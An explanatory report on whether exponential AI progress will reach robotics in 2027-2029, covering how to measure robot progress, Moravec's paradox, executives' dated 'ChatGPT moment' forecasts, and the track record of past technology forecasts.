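# Will Exponential Progress in AI Extend to Robotics in the Near Term?

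## What would exponential progress in robotics look like?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a program. Factories have used robot arms since the 1960s, mostly to repeat one movement in one place. Artificial intelligence (AI) that works only with text, code and images has advanced much faster than robotics in recent years. Several measures of its abilities have grown exponentially, and some company leaders and researchers expect robots to follow within a year or two. Here, "near term" means 2027 to 2029. Whether robotics makes exponential progress in those three years depends a good deal on the measure used, because some obvious measures cannot grow exponentially.

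### Growth and ceilings

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time stays fixed. "Exponential" describes only the shape of the growth, though people often use it to mean "very fast". The speed depends on the doubling time. From the start of 2027 to the end of 2029, a quantity that doubles every year grows eightfold, one that doubles every six months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every three months grows about 4,000-fold.

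Exponential growth eventually runs into a limit. The usual result is an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens, and flattens as the quantity nears that limit. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so regular doublings are poor evidence about how far away the limit is.

The success rate, the most common score in robotics, cannot exceed 100%, so a robot that completes 60% of its attempts cannot double its score. One solution is to use the odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure and have no upper limit. A 50% success rate is odds of 1, 90% is odds of 9, and 99% is odds of 99. If the odds double in every period, the success rate climbs from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The gains shrink from 17 percentage points to three even though the odds grow at a constant rate. A success rate that follows the standard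 S-curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−kt)), has odds p/(1 − p) = e^(kt), which grow exponentially.

How fast robotics appears to be improving can depend on the measure. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best robot-control programs across a set of benchmarks. On five of these benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best program completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Over the same period, Playground's measure of relative capability, which is based on the odds of beating an older robot-control model called π0, rose more than ninefold. However, a program can beat a weak rival almost every time and still fail the task. Robotics relies on such contests partly to save money. According to *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from the robotics blog itcanthink, individual trials on robots are extremely expensive, and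 tournaments need fewer of them.

Failures per hour is often a more useful measure than success rate for people who work beside a robot. A laundry-folding robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, according to a February 2026 review of robot abilities by the research organisation Epoch AI. That is about five failures a day. If engineers halved the failure rate every year from 2027 through 2029, the robot would fail about once every day and a half, but its success rate would rise only to a little over 99.9%.

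### From sensors to motors

Every robot of this kind runs a loop. Sensors, such as cameras and gauges in the joints, measure the state of the robot's body and surroundings. A policy, the program or neural network that chooses the robot's next action, uses these measurements to compute a command. Motors carry out the command, and the sensors measure the result. A legged robot falls over if the loop runs too slowly, and *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, puts the required rate at roughly 83 cycles a second. An arm on a fixed base can tolerate a slower loop because it stays upright while the policy computes.

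An engineer writes the policy for a traditional industrial robot by hand. Epoch AI gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. Most industrial robots in use today follow scripts like this or are controlled by a person. They can do one job extremely well but be useless for a different one.

A robot model is a neural network that replaces the script. Engineers train it to control robots, usually on broad data first and then on particular tasks. One prominent kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), maps camera images and a written instruction to robot motions. Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* said that somebody teleoperates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers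 then train a model on the recordings. This method has achieved more than he expected. He had assumed that inserting a key would require a sense of force, but then learned that the company Physical Intelligence had done it using only cameras and more demonstrations.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose language and multimodal models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A frontier model can control a robot by setting the motor torques itself, writing controller code, training a new controller, or giving instructions to a robot model that handles the movement. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues reported that the models they tested mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, and did far better when they supervised a ready-made policy. The researchers paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command, so slowness does not explain those failures.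 In real time, speed would be a further obstacle, because the models produced a command only once every few seconds, at least 200 times too slowly to control legs.

Whether exponential growth in AI extends to robots may depend on this last arrangement. The blogger ameliakmichael argued in August 2026 that AI and robotics were only weakly coupled. Many robot models contain a small language model (3 billion parameters in π0) that parses the instruction and recognises the objects. It was already good enough at that, so a better one did not improve the arm's movements. The same post raised the possibility that frontier models might one day command robots themselves, bypassing the slow collection of robot data. By late November, general-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated robot model.

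### Ten steps in a row

Putting a plate on a stove takes a robot several steps: find the plate, reach it, align the gripper, grasp, lift, carry, lower, and let go. If a chore has ten such steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the robot has about a 60% chance of finishing (0.95^10).

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same arithmetic to calculate how long a chain can get. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. That chance falls to a chosen level s at length H = ln(s)/ln(p). With s set at one half, the formula gives the following values.

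| Success per step | Chance of finishing ten steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | about 14 |
| 99% | 90% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | about 693 |

Raising the success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the chain of steps a system can feasibly complete ten times longer. Progress that seems to be slowing on single steps can therefore be exponential growth in the length of the task. This is a large part of why people find the time horizon appealing as a measure, since it tracks how long a task can be, in the time a skilled human would need, for an AI system to complete it in 50% of attempts.

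The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that the robot never recovers from a mistake. The last assumption is too pessimistic for robots. Berman and colleagues note that an error at any stage of a grasp can ruin the attempt, but that the arm can usually correct it. Suppose the robot in the example detects each failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success. Its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it finishes all ten steps about 98% of the time instead of 60%, with no improvement in dexterity. Some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be retried. Errors can also make later errors more likely. When Sinha and colleagues had language models keep a running sum over many turns, the models became less accurate once their context contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reasoned before answering did not show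 this effect.

Even on more favorable assumptions, AI systems can achieve high reliability only on much shorter tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant failure rate fits data on software tasks fairly well. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the tasks an AI system completes 99% of the time are only about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since concluded that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on, which would make success on shorter tasks worse than the simple model predicts and the one-seventieth figure too generous. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that the usual success curves can't show whether failure rates decline within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce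 the same curve. Either way, demanding more reliability greatly shortens the tasks AI systems can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the feasible task length by a factor of four to six.

So a good demonstration can be genuine and still be a long way from a useful product. The robot with ten steps at 95% and no second tries has about a 94% chance of completing its chore perfectly at least once in three filmed attempts. If it does the same chore twice a day in a home, it will fail about 24 times a month. The home will also contain plates and cupboards that are new to the robot, and Epoch AI found that most demonstrations showed robots tuned to a specific task in a specific setting. Few tested transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. The roboticist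 Hans Moravec made a similar complaint about the fashions of the 1980s in *The Universal Robot* (1991), writing that each approach produces "simple showcase demonstrations, then bogs down on real problems".

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec is better known for observing in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more easily than they could acquire "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people do not notice the difficulty. Abstract thought, by his account, is perhaps 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon University had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but robotics had produced only an unreliable machine for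 moving the pieces.

Moravec expected growing computing power to close the gap described by his paradox. In the 1991 essay, he estimated that robots with human perception and movement would arrive around 2030 to 2040.

Writers disagree about how much Moravec's paradox predicts. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (Narayanan, 2026) objects that nobody has tested it. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines bore researchers, and tasks that are hopeless for both attract little serious work, so the remaining examples fit the pattern because of how they were selected. This is a fair objection to a general law of AI, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that movement is hard to engineer. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) defends that claim as one signal among many. Erdil expects machines to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before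 plumbing or surgery, because evolution has been improving for much longer the skills that the manual jobs need.

The paradox seems right so far about the order of progress, but it doesn't tell us when each advance will come. Narayanan notes that computer vision, like robotics, was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it around 2012. The paradox may explain why robots came late, but it gives almost no information about how fast they will improve once they start.

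### What counts as a breakthrough

Roboticists hope for a "ChatGPT moment", according to The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era*. ChatGPT had a striking new ability, was cheap to use, and reached millions of people within weeks. Software can achieve all three at once because copies cost next to nothing. Robots can achieve one without the others, so a forecast of a "breakthrough" could refer to ability, price, or adoption.

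Exponential progress could mean that robots become able to do new things. Physical Intelligence's robot opened a lockbox and a door with a key, which Epoch AI counts as real progress in precision. The robot took about five times as long as a person, and the company's success rate across the set of challenges that included these tasks averaged around 52%. If ability were improving exponentially, the odds of success or the length of tasks robots can complete would double at regular intervals, ideally on objects the robots had not seen before.

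Exponential progress could mean that robots do things reliably and cheaply, as measured by failures per hour and cost per finished task. The best results on these measures come from narrow jobs. Roboticists told Epoch AI that robots handling goods in warehouses, where the operator can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot, succeed more than 99% of the time.

Exponential progress could also mean that many robots are at work. This doesn't require new abilities. Amazon has deployed more than a million robotic units, most of them with limited autonomy. New abilities also don't lead quickly to widespread use. Narayanan cites electric power, which took 40 years to replace steam in factories, and the robotaxi company Waymo, which began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. A robot model could double its odds of success every few months from 2027 to 2029 and still be used only in pilot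 projects for all three years.

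## Who expects a breakthrough year for robots, and what exactly do they predict?

Wang Xingxing, founder and chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said at an industrial fair in Shanghai in October 2026 that robotics could have its "ChatGPT moment" within one or two years. He thought GPT-7, a model due from OpenAI in 2027, "could directly crack the problems" of embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body), according to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, which relayed a South China Morning Post report.

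Less than eight weeks earlier, he had been much more cautious. At a robot conference in Beijing on August 20, he said the moment was two to three years away at the fastest and "5 or even 10 years at the slowest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*). Between the two statements, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He said Unitree had tried the model on many kinds of robots and the results were "actually very good" (China Daily, 2026, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*). He added that his biggest mistake of the past decade or so was "not believing in AI enough".

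Seeing a new model work on your own robots is a good reason to change a forecast, but Wang Xingxing also has a lot of money at stake. He gave the cautious forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460% on their stock market debut. By October the share price had plunged, according to *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅). The analysis lists makers of robot bodies among the likely winners if general-purpose models take over as robot brains, and Unitree is best known for its robot bodies. His financial interest doesn't make the October forecast wrong, but it is a reason to look at his earlier ones.

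### Five forecasts in fourteen months

In August 2025, Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing expected robotics' "ChatGPT moment" in one to five years, according to Yicai's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025). The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025) gives his estimate that same week as one to three years. By April 2026, his estimate was two to three years, according to eHangzhou's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026). Ten days after the Shanghai speech, he widened the range again, according to Jiemian's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026).

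| When he spoke | How long he expected it to take | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | one to five years | August 2026 to August 2030 |
| April 2026 | two to three years | April 2028 to April 2029 |
| August 2026 | two to ten years | August 2028 to August 2036 |
| October 12, 2026 | one or two years | October 2027 to October 2028 |
| October 22, 2026 | one to two, or two to three years | October 2027 to October 2029 |

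Over fourteen months, Unitree's founder pushed his earliest date back by fourteen months, but he also made the test much harder. In August 2025, a humanoid only had to hand a bottle of water to someone sitting in a large group in an unfamiliar place. By that November, it had to complete about 80% of the tasks people gave it in speech or writing, as Li (2025) reported in *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence*. Since April 2026, the standard has been 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments. A robot might well hand over the water years before it could do most chores in most homes, so the early and late forecasts are about different events.

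The late predictions do share a definition, but they still vary widely. Irving Chen, a regional director at Unitree, said in July 2026 that the "GPT moment" for robots was two to five years away, according to KrASIA's *China's Unitree says "GPT moment" for robots remains years away*. Within three months, Unitree's head had given both a longer range and a much shorter one.

### Other executives, other deadlines

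Wang Xiaogang chairs ACE Robotics, a Chinese startup that builds world models, which predict how a scene will change when a robot acts on it. In an August 2026 Reuters interview, carried by Gulf Times as *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), he said he expected that moment by the end of 2027. He expects more data to help bring it about. He estimated that the whole industry had collected roughly 100,000 hours, far too little, and said ACE would gather tens of millions of hours within two years by fitting production-line workers with light sensors. That would be at least a hundredfold increase, but the two years would end in about August 2028, eight months after his date for the breakthrough. ACE raised more than $100 million in the first half of 2026 and wants to go public as soon as the rules allow.

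Wang He, the founder and chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Galbot, gives a date one year later. He said in July 2026 that the industry could reach its "ChatGPT moment" by the end of 2028, judging by how fast data was accumulating and models were converging. China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026) also reports him saying that robot models could succeed at 70 to 80% of tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for.

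Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects the breakthrough in two to three years, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of a 2026 podcast. In 2025 he said only that the "humanoid robots moment" was not "very far away", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Humanoid Robots Are Coming And They Will Take Over Jobs*. He now has a product to promote, since OpenAI is hiring for a new robotics division after closing its previous one in 2020 because it thought it could reach general AI faster without robots, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. In August 2026 Altman said that the company would "definitely" make humanoids, which Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software* describes as a statement of intent with no release date.

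Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips and simulation software that many robot companies use. In January 2025 he said robotics' ChatGPT moment was "around the corner". A year later it was "nearly here" in his keynote speech and "here" in the press release, as Fortune (2026) noted. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quotes him describing the moment for "physical AI", which includes robots and self-driving cars, as "when machines begin to understand, reason and act in the real world". It is hard to imagine an observation that would refute this, since machines have been beginning to do those things for decades.

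Huang made a much riskier forecast in a question-and-answer session that week. Asked how long humanoid robots would take to reach human-level ability, he answered "This year" (TechSpot, 2026). By late October this forecast looked almost certain to fail. Liang (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* that a robot demonstration at Nvidia's event on October 21 exposed limits in motion control, in understanding instructions and in stability. One bad demonstration is weak evidence, but Wang Xingxing, who has a strong interest in promoting humanoids, said the same month that Unitree had not deployed its robots on a large scale because they were still not efficient or versatile enough.

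### Ninety percent by the end of 2026

Jacob Rintamaki, who writes about robotics, made a more careful forecast for 2026. Early that year, he wrote in *The One Nine Thesis* that robots could be manipulating objects at human speed, with at least 90% "general-purpose reliability in the real world", by the end of the year.

Rintamaki argued that robotics could improve in many ways at once, and lists eight, including simulation, internet video, first-person video, teleoperation, and letting a model compute for longer before it acts. Some had barely been used. The robot company 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation in a recent paper, and Rintamaki thought both could grow more than a hundredfold within the year. This is a decent reason to expect fast progress, but it doesn't justify the 90% figure, because the argument doesn't include an estimate of how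 much each hundredfold increase would improve reliability.

The forecast sets three conditions, and robots still seem to be short of all of them.

- On speed, Physical Intelligence's lock-opening robot was still far slower than a person early in the year, and in August Wang Xingxing conceded that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers.
- On generality, he said in the same speech that engineers had to retrain those robots for every new task.
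- On reliability, GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of tasks in its best setup on RoboLab-120, a benchmark that Huxiu describes, but that was in simulation.

Rintamaki's forecast has a number and a date, so readers will reasonably take it as a prediction, and it looks likely to be wrong. Strictly speaking, nothing could refute it, because Rintamaki wrote "could be" and admitted that the evaluations needed to check the claim "remain primitive". Rintamaki was more accurate in expecting a year of surprises. The largest was that general-purpose language models started to control robots well, which was not among the eight ways to improve.

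### The doubters

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects much less. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, published in March 2026, he wrote, "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He argues elsewhere that today's training data lack the touch information that skilled hands rely on. Brooks also has a stake in this, because he co-founded a company that makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

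Because Brooks specifies "deployable," a robot hand would count against his prediction if it tied shoelaces all day for a paying customer, but not if it only did so on film in a laboratory. "Pathetic" is harder to define, and someone defending the prediction could apply it to a hand half as good as a person's. But Brooks has promised to score the prediction in public every January 1.

Brooks and Wang Xingxing could both be right. Many household tasks, such as carrying laundry, loading a dishwasher or fetching a drink, don't need anything close to a human hand. A robot with a crude gripper that was excellent at choosing its next action might complete 80% of the tasks people gave it and still fail to button a shirt. The two agree about where the difficulty lies. Wang said in August that his robots' movements could go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters".

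Brooks also predicts that walking humanoids will remain unsafe for people to be near "without new types of mechanical systems". If safe ones appear by 2036, he could still defend the prediction by citing their legs and motors, and people will argue about whether those count as new.

Another doubt is whether robotics will have a single "moment" at all, even if robots improve very quickly. Fortune points out that the kind of model behind ChatGPT had existed for several years before the product appeared in late 2022, and that ChatGPT changed the experience of using it. To offer an equally good experience, a robot company would need good enough motors, sensors, safety systems and prices, which tend to improve separately and gradually. Every new user would also need access to a machine that somebody has built.

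It is hard to say how common each of these views is among specialists. Chen Zhe, an investor, gave Huxiu a second-hand impression of opinion at IROS, a leading robotics conference, in late September 2026. About a third of people there thought that language models would eventually solve everything. The largest group expected general-purpose models and specialised robot models to share the work, and the rest thought that general-purpose models would never really master the physical world. These views concern which kind of model will succeed, not when, so even someone in the first group could expect to wait twenty years. The AI Corner reports that smart people's guesses about timing range from this year to twenty years from now.

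None of the forecasters above gave a probability, so their predictions are hard to grade. "Within one or two years" might mean 90% confidence or 40%. If the breakthrough hasn't come by October 2028, a 90% forecast would be a serious error, while a 40% forecast would still be respectable.

### Three versions that someone could check

People use "ChatGPT moment" for at least three different things, and each can be turned into a test.

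One prediction is about ability in unfamiliar places. Wang Xingxing's 80/80 standard (80% of tasks in 80% of places) is the most precise version, but somebody other than the manufacturer would still have to choose the homes and tasks, rule out remote operators, and set a time limit. Suppose the testers set 20 equally hard tasks in each home and pass the robot there if it completes at least 16. A robot that succeeds at exactly 80% of tasks would pass in only about 63% of homes, because chance would put its score below 16 in the rest. It would need a true success rate of about 84% to pass in 80% of homes. Even with 50 homes, the measured pass rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

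Wang He's version is about new tasks rather than new places. At a Shanghai exhibition in July, spectators kept moving the bread and cups while Galbot's robot made breakfast, and the robot found them and carried on. That was impressive, but the job was familiar and only the scene changed. His claim is about jobs the model wasn't trained to do, so a fair test would need a list of tasks that outsiders kept secret until the day of the test.

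Another version of the prediction depends on public access. Altman says ChatGPT mattered because anyone could try it, and that robotics needs to let a person type a command, watch a robot do something difficult, and feel the same amazement, even from another room. A company might manage this with a few hundred robots in a warehouse and a website. It should count only if members of the public can choose the command, since a menu of rehearsed tricks would prove very little. By this standard, the "very cool" humanoid demonstration that Altman has reportedly promised for 2027 would not count, however good it was.

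The third version, which is what many people mean by the phrase, is that a technology has moved from an idea into widespread use. Even the optimists expect this to take longer. Wang Xiaogang thinks broad commercial use will come in 2031 or 2032, four to five years after a breakthrough in late 2027. In February 2026, Wang Xingxing put large-scale adoption three to five years away, and no more than a decade, according to TechNode (2026). Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot* reports that Elon Musk has called Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, the company's hardest product to scale because its parts and supply chain are largely new.

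Hours of paid work without human help would be a much better measure of robot adoption than the number of robots produced. A Chinese vice-minister said in July that the country made about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and would make more than 100,000 in 2026. That is a fivefold rise in a year when, by Wang Xingxing's own account, humanoids still needed retraining for each new task.

The table below lists a deadline for each forecast and an observation that would count against it. Where the forecaster was vague, the observation is based on a reasonable reading of what they said.

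| Forecaster | Deadline | What would show the forecast to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | end of 2026 | People still do most manual jobs faster and better than any humanoid |
| Wang Xiaogang | end of 2027 | No robot can do a wide range of tasks in unfamiliar places (he set no threshold) |
| Wang Xingxing | October 2028, or October 2029 on his wider range | No robot passes the 80/80 test in homes that outsiders choose |
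| Wang He | end of 2028 | The best robot models succeed at fewer than 70% of tasks kept out of their training |
| Sam Altman | 2029 | The public still can't give a capable robot commands of their own |
| Rodney Brooks | January 1, 2036 | Robots on sale do fine handwork about as well and as fast as people |

Most of these deadlines fall between 2027 and 2029, so most of the forecasts can be checked by the end of 2029. But they may not show whether progress is exponential. None of the forecasters gave a starting success rate, so we would learn little about how fast robots had been improving even if a forecast proved correct. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. If robots already succeed at half of the tasks people give them in unfamiliar homes, their odds are 1 to 1 and only have to double twice, which would take two years at one doubling a year. If they succeed at one in ten, the odds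 have to grow 36-fold, and reaching 80% in two years would take a doubling about every four and a half months.

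## How often have forecasts like these failed?

Estimates of the probability of a robotics breakthrough usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar forecasts have come true or similar events have happened. If 100 executives had promised a breakthrough within two years and ten had been right, the base rate would be 10%, and you would want a good reason to give the next executive's promise a much higher probability.

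Deciding which forecasts count as the same kind is difficult. When Unitree's Wang Xingxing said in October 2026 that the moment was one or two years away, his forecast could be classed as one about robots, one about AI, a short-range one, or one by someone with robots to sell. Each description puts him in a different group of past forecasters, or reference class, and the groups have very different records. There is no rule for choosing the correct class. Narrower classes resemble his case more closely but have fewer members.

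### When people kept score

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list, and they judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggests that forecasters did better on computers because computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so there was a trend to extend.

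Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, one of them a 1991 adventure novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

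Those are impressive scores for forecasts made 20 or more years ahead, but the standard was lenient. A technology counted as fully real if anyone in a developed country had a tested prototype, was selling it, or was using it experimentally. Most of the scientists gave full marks to the forecast that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, though such vehicles didn't have to be common. Robots could meet that standard for most household chores years before they passed Wang Xingxing's 80/80 test.

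Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much stricter test. Each forecast they assessed named a year, and it succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after that date. A two-year forecast would have to come true within about seven months of its date, so an event a year early would count as a miss. By this rule, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14% of longer ones.

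The 38% is probably the best general base rate for the dates that robot executives give, though they may do worse. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, and the executives' dates are mostly expert opinion with little calculation behind them. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 review for the US Defense Department that also favoured trend methods for timing. That review is not independent of Fye and colleagues' study, because Carie Mullins worked on both.

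Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the other forecasts they studied, though they could not explain why from their data. This result counts against the view that physical technology is always harder to forecast.

Forecasts of AI itself have a worse reputation, partly because of *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper analyzes 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, each reduced to a single year. Of the 62 predictions it classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, far enough off that nobody would check them soon. Another 15 predictions in the database had already failed, and those had clustered at a similar distance.

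The paper's most famous finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions, not who they were. Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. Researchers working on general AI placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists. The samples are small, but the groups seem to differ.

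The fifteen failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all fifteen forecasts failed for the same reason, that nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. If ten robotics executives name 2028 and nothing happens, we will likewise have learned only one thing about the world from their ten forecasts.

Forecasts that assume exponential progress have also failed. In *futurist predictions*, Luu scored the predictions of several well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Luu listed a reliance on exponential progress in computers and biotechnology among the habits behind Kaku's predictions.

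### Brooks marks his own predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and he has scored them every January since. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. People thought he was a pessimist in 2018. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that the predictions had held up well, though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall.

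| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | Earliest date he gave | What he found in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No demonstration, and he expected none in use this decade |
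| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | No general solution in sight |
| Dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy | 2030 | Very slow progress on hands with fingers, much better suction grippers |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory and no repetitive habits | 2023 in a laboratory, 2025 in use | Too optimistic, because memory was still missing |

By the middle of 2026, Brooks was confident enough to declare the 2028 dates for parcels and elder care correct 18 months early.

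This is a good record, but "no earlier than" is a safe kind of prediction because it comes true whether the event is late or never happens. Predicting "no earlier than 2100" for every item would be right nearly every time and tell us nothing. Brooks took more risk than that, since many of his dates were close. The robotics rows show that he was right to doubt people who promised these things sooner, but not that he knows when they will come.

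Brooks sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and calls himself lucky on the date, but he didn't foresee that it would be large language models. He also missed the rise of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38% a year, doubling roughly every two years. Physical technology, even a large and dangerous machine, can thus grow exponentially for a long time, though Brooks considers that rate very high for anything so complex.

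Whether another forecast failed depends on who judges it. Brooks had said that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. In 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his forecast, but he didn't count it as a miss because remote staff help the cars. He has a point about the technology, but a passenger would probably say his forecast was wrong.

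### Optimus is late again

Brooks lists 18 forecasts by major executives about self-driving cars that have passed their target dates, and none came true. The closest equivalent for humanoid robots is Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla's Optimus, because he has publicly given dates for it for years.

In August 2021, Elon Musk said that Tesla would probably have a prototype of its humanoid robot the following year, and the company showed one in September 2022. His forecasts of when Tesla would sell robots to other companies have been much less accurate.

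| When Musk spoke | When customers outside Tesla would get robots |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Perhaps by the end of 2025 |
| July 2024 | "Hopefully" in high volume in 2026 |
| January 2025 | Perhaps from the second half of 2026 |
| October 2026 | Around the end of 2027 |

The target date slipped by two years over a period of two and a half years. At that rate, the first customer would get a robot in about 2032. An extrapolation from two endpoints isn't very reliable, but it shows how little a target 14 months away means when earlier targets slipped despite being 20 months away or less.

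Musk also said in January 2025 that Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 of the robots that year, but would probably fall short and build several thousand. Tesla did not announce until October 21, 2026 that its factory in Fremont, California had started production and built the first robots of mass-production quality. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) notes that Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or sales. According to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026), Musk said that the line would take at least another year to reach its planned capacity of a million robots a year, about 20,000 a week, and that parts of the design were still changing.

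Musk blamed the latest Optimus delay on hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Better AI could fix only the last of these. Hands and durability require what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", where progress comes from a lot of money and effort rather than a new idea. They argue that people are quite good at estimating how long grind will take if they are not directly involved in the project, but Musk is directly involved in Optimus.

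### Forecasts that were too slow

People who forecast AI's performance on tests have often made the opposite mistake and predicted too little progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected nearly 13% by June 2022 and about half by 2025. A Google model had solved 50% by the end of June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.

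A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included a question about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records on other subjects, gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025. AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This doesn't refute the specialists' forecast, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. But the superforecasters missed badly, and the specialists were less wrong.

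Some confident claims about what AI would never do have failed even faster. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. Within a year, GPT-4 could describe what happens to the object. But describing this is much easier than pushing the table without spilling anything.

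Armstrong and Sotala distinguished problems that can be solved by steady work from those that need new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, whose solution date they considered almost impossible to predict. They took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not imminent. They were right that it would take a while, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. But the 150 years of failure were very little help in predicting how long the wait would be once a new tool existed.

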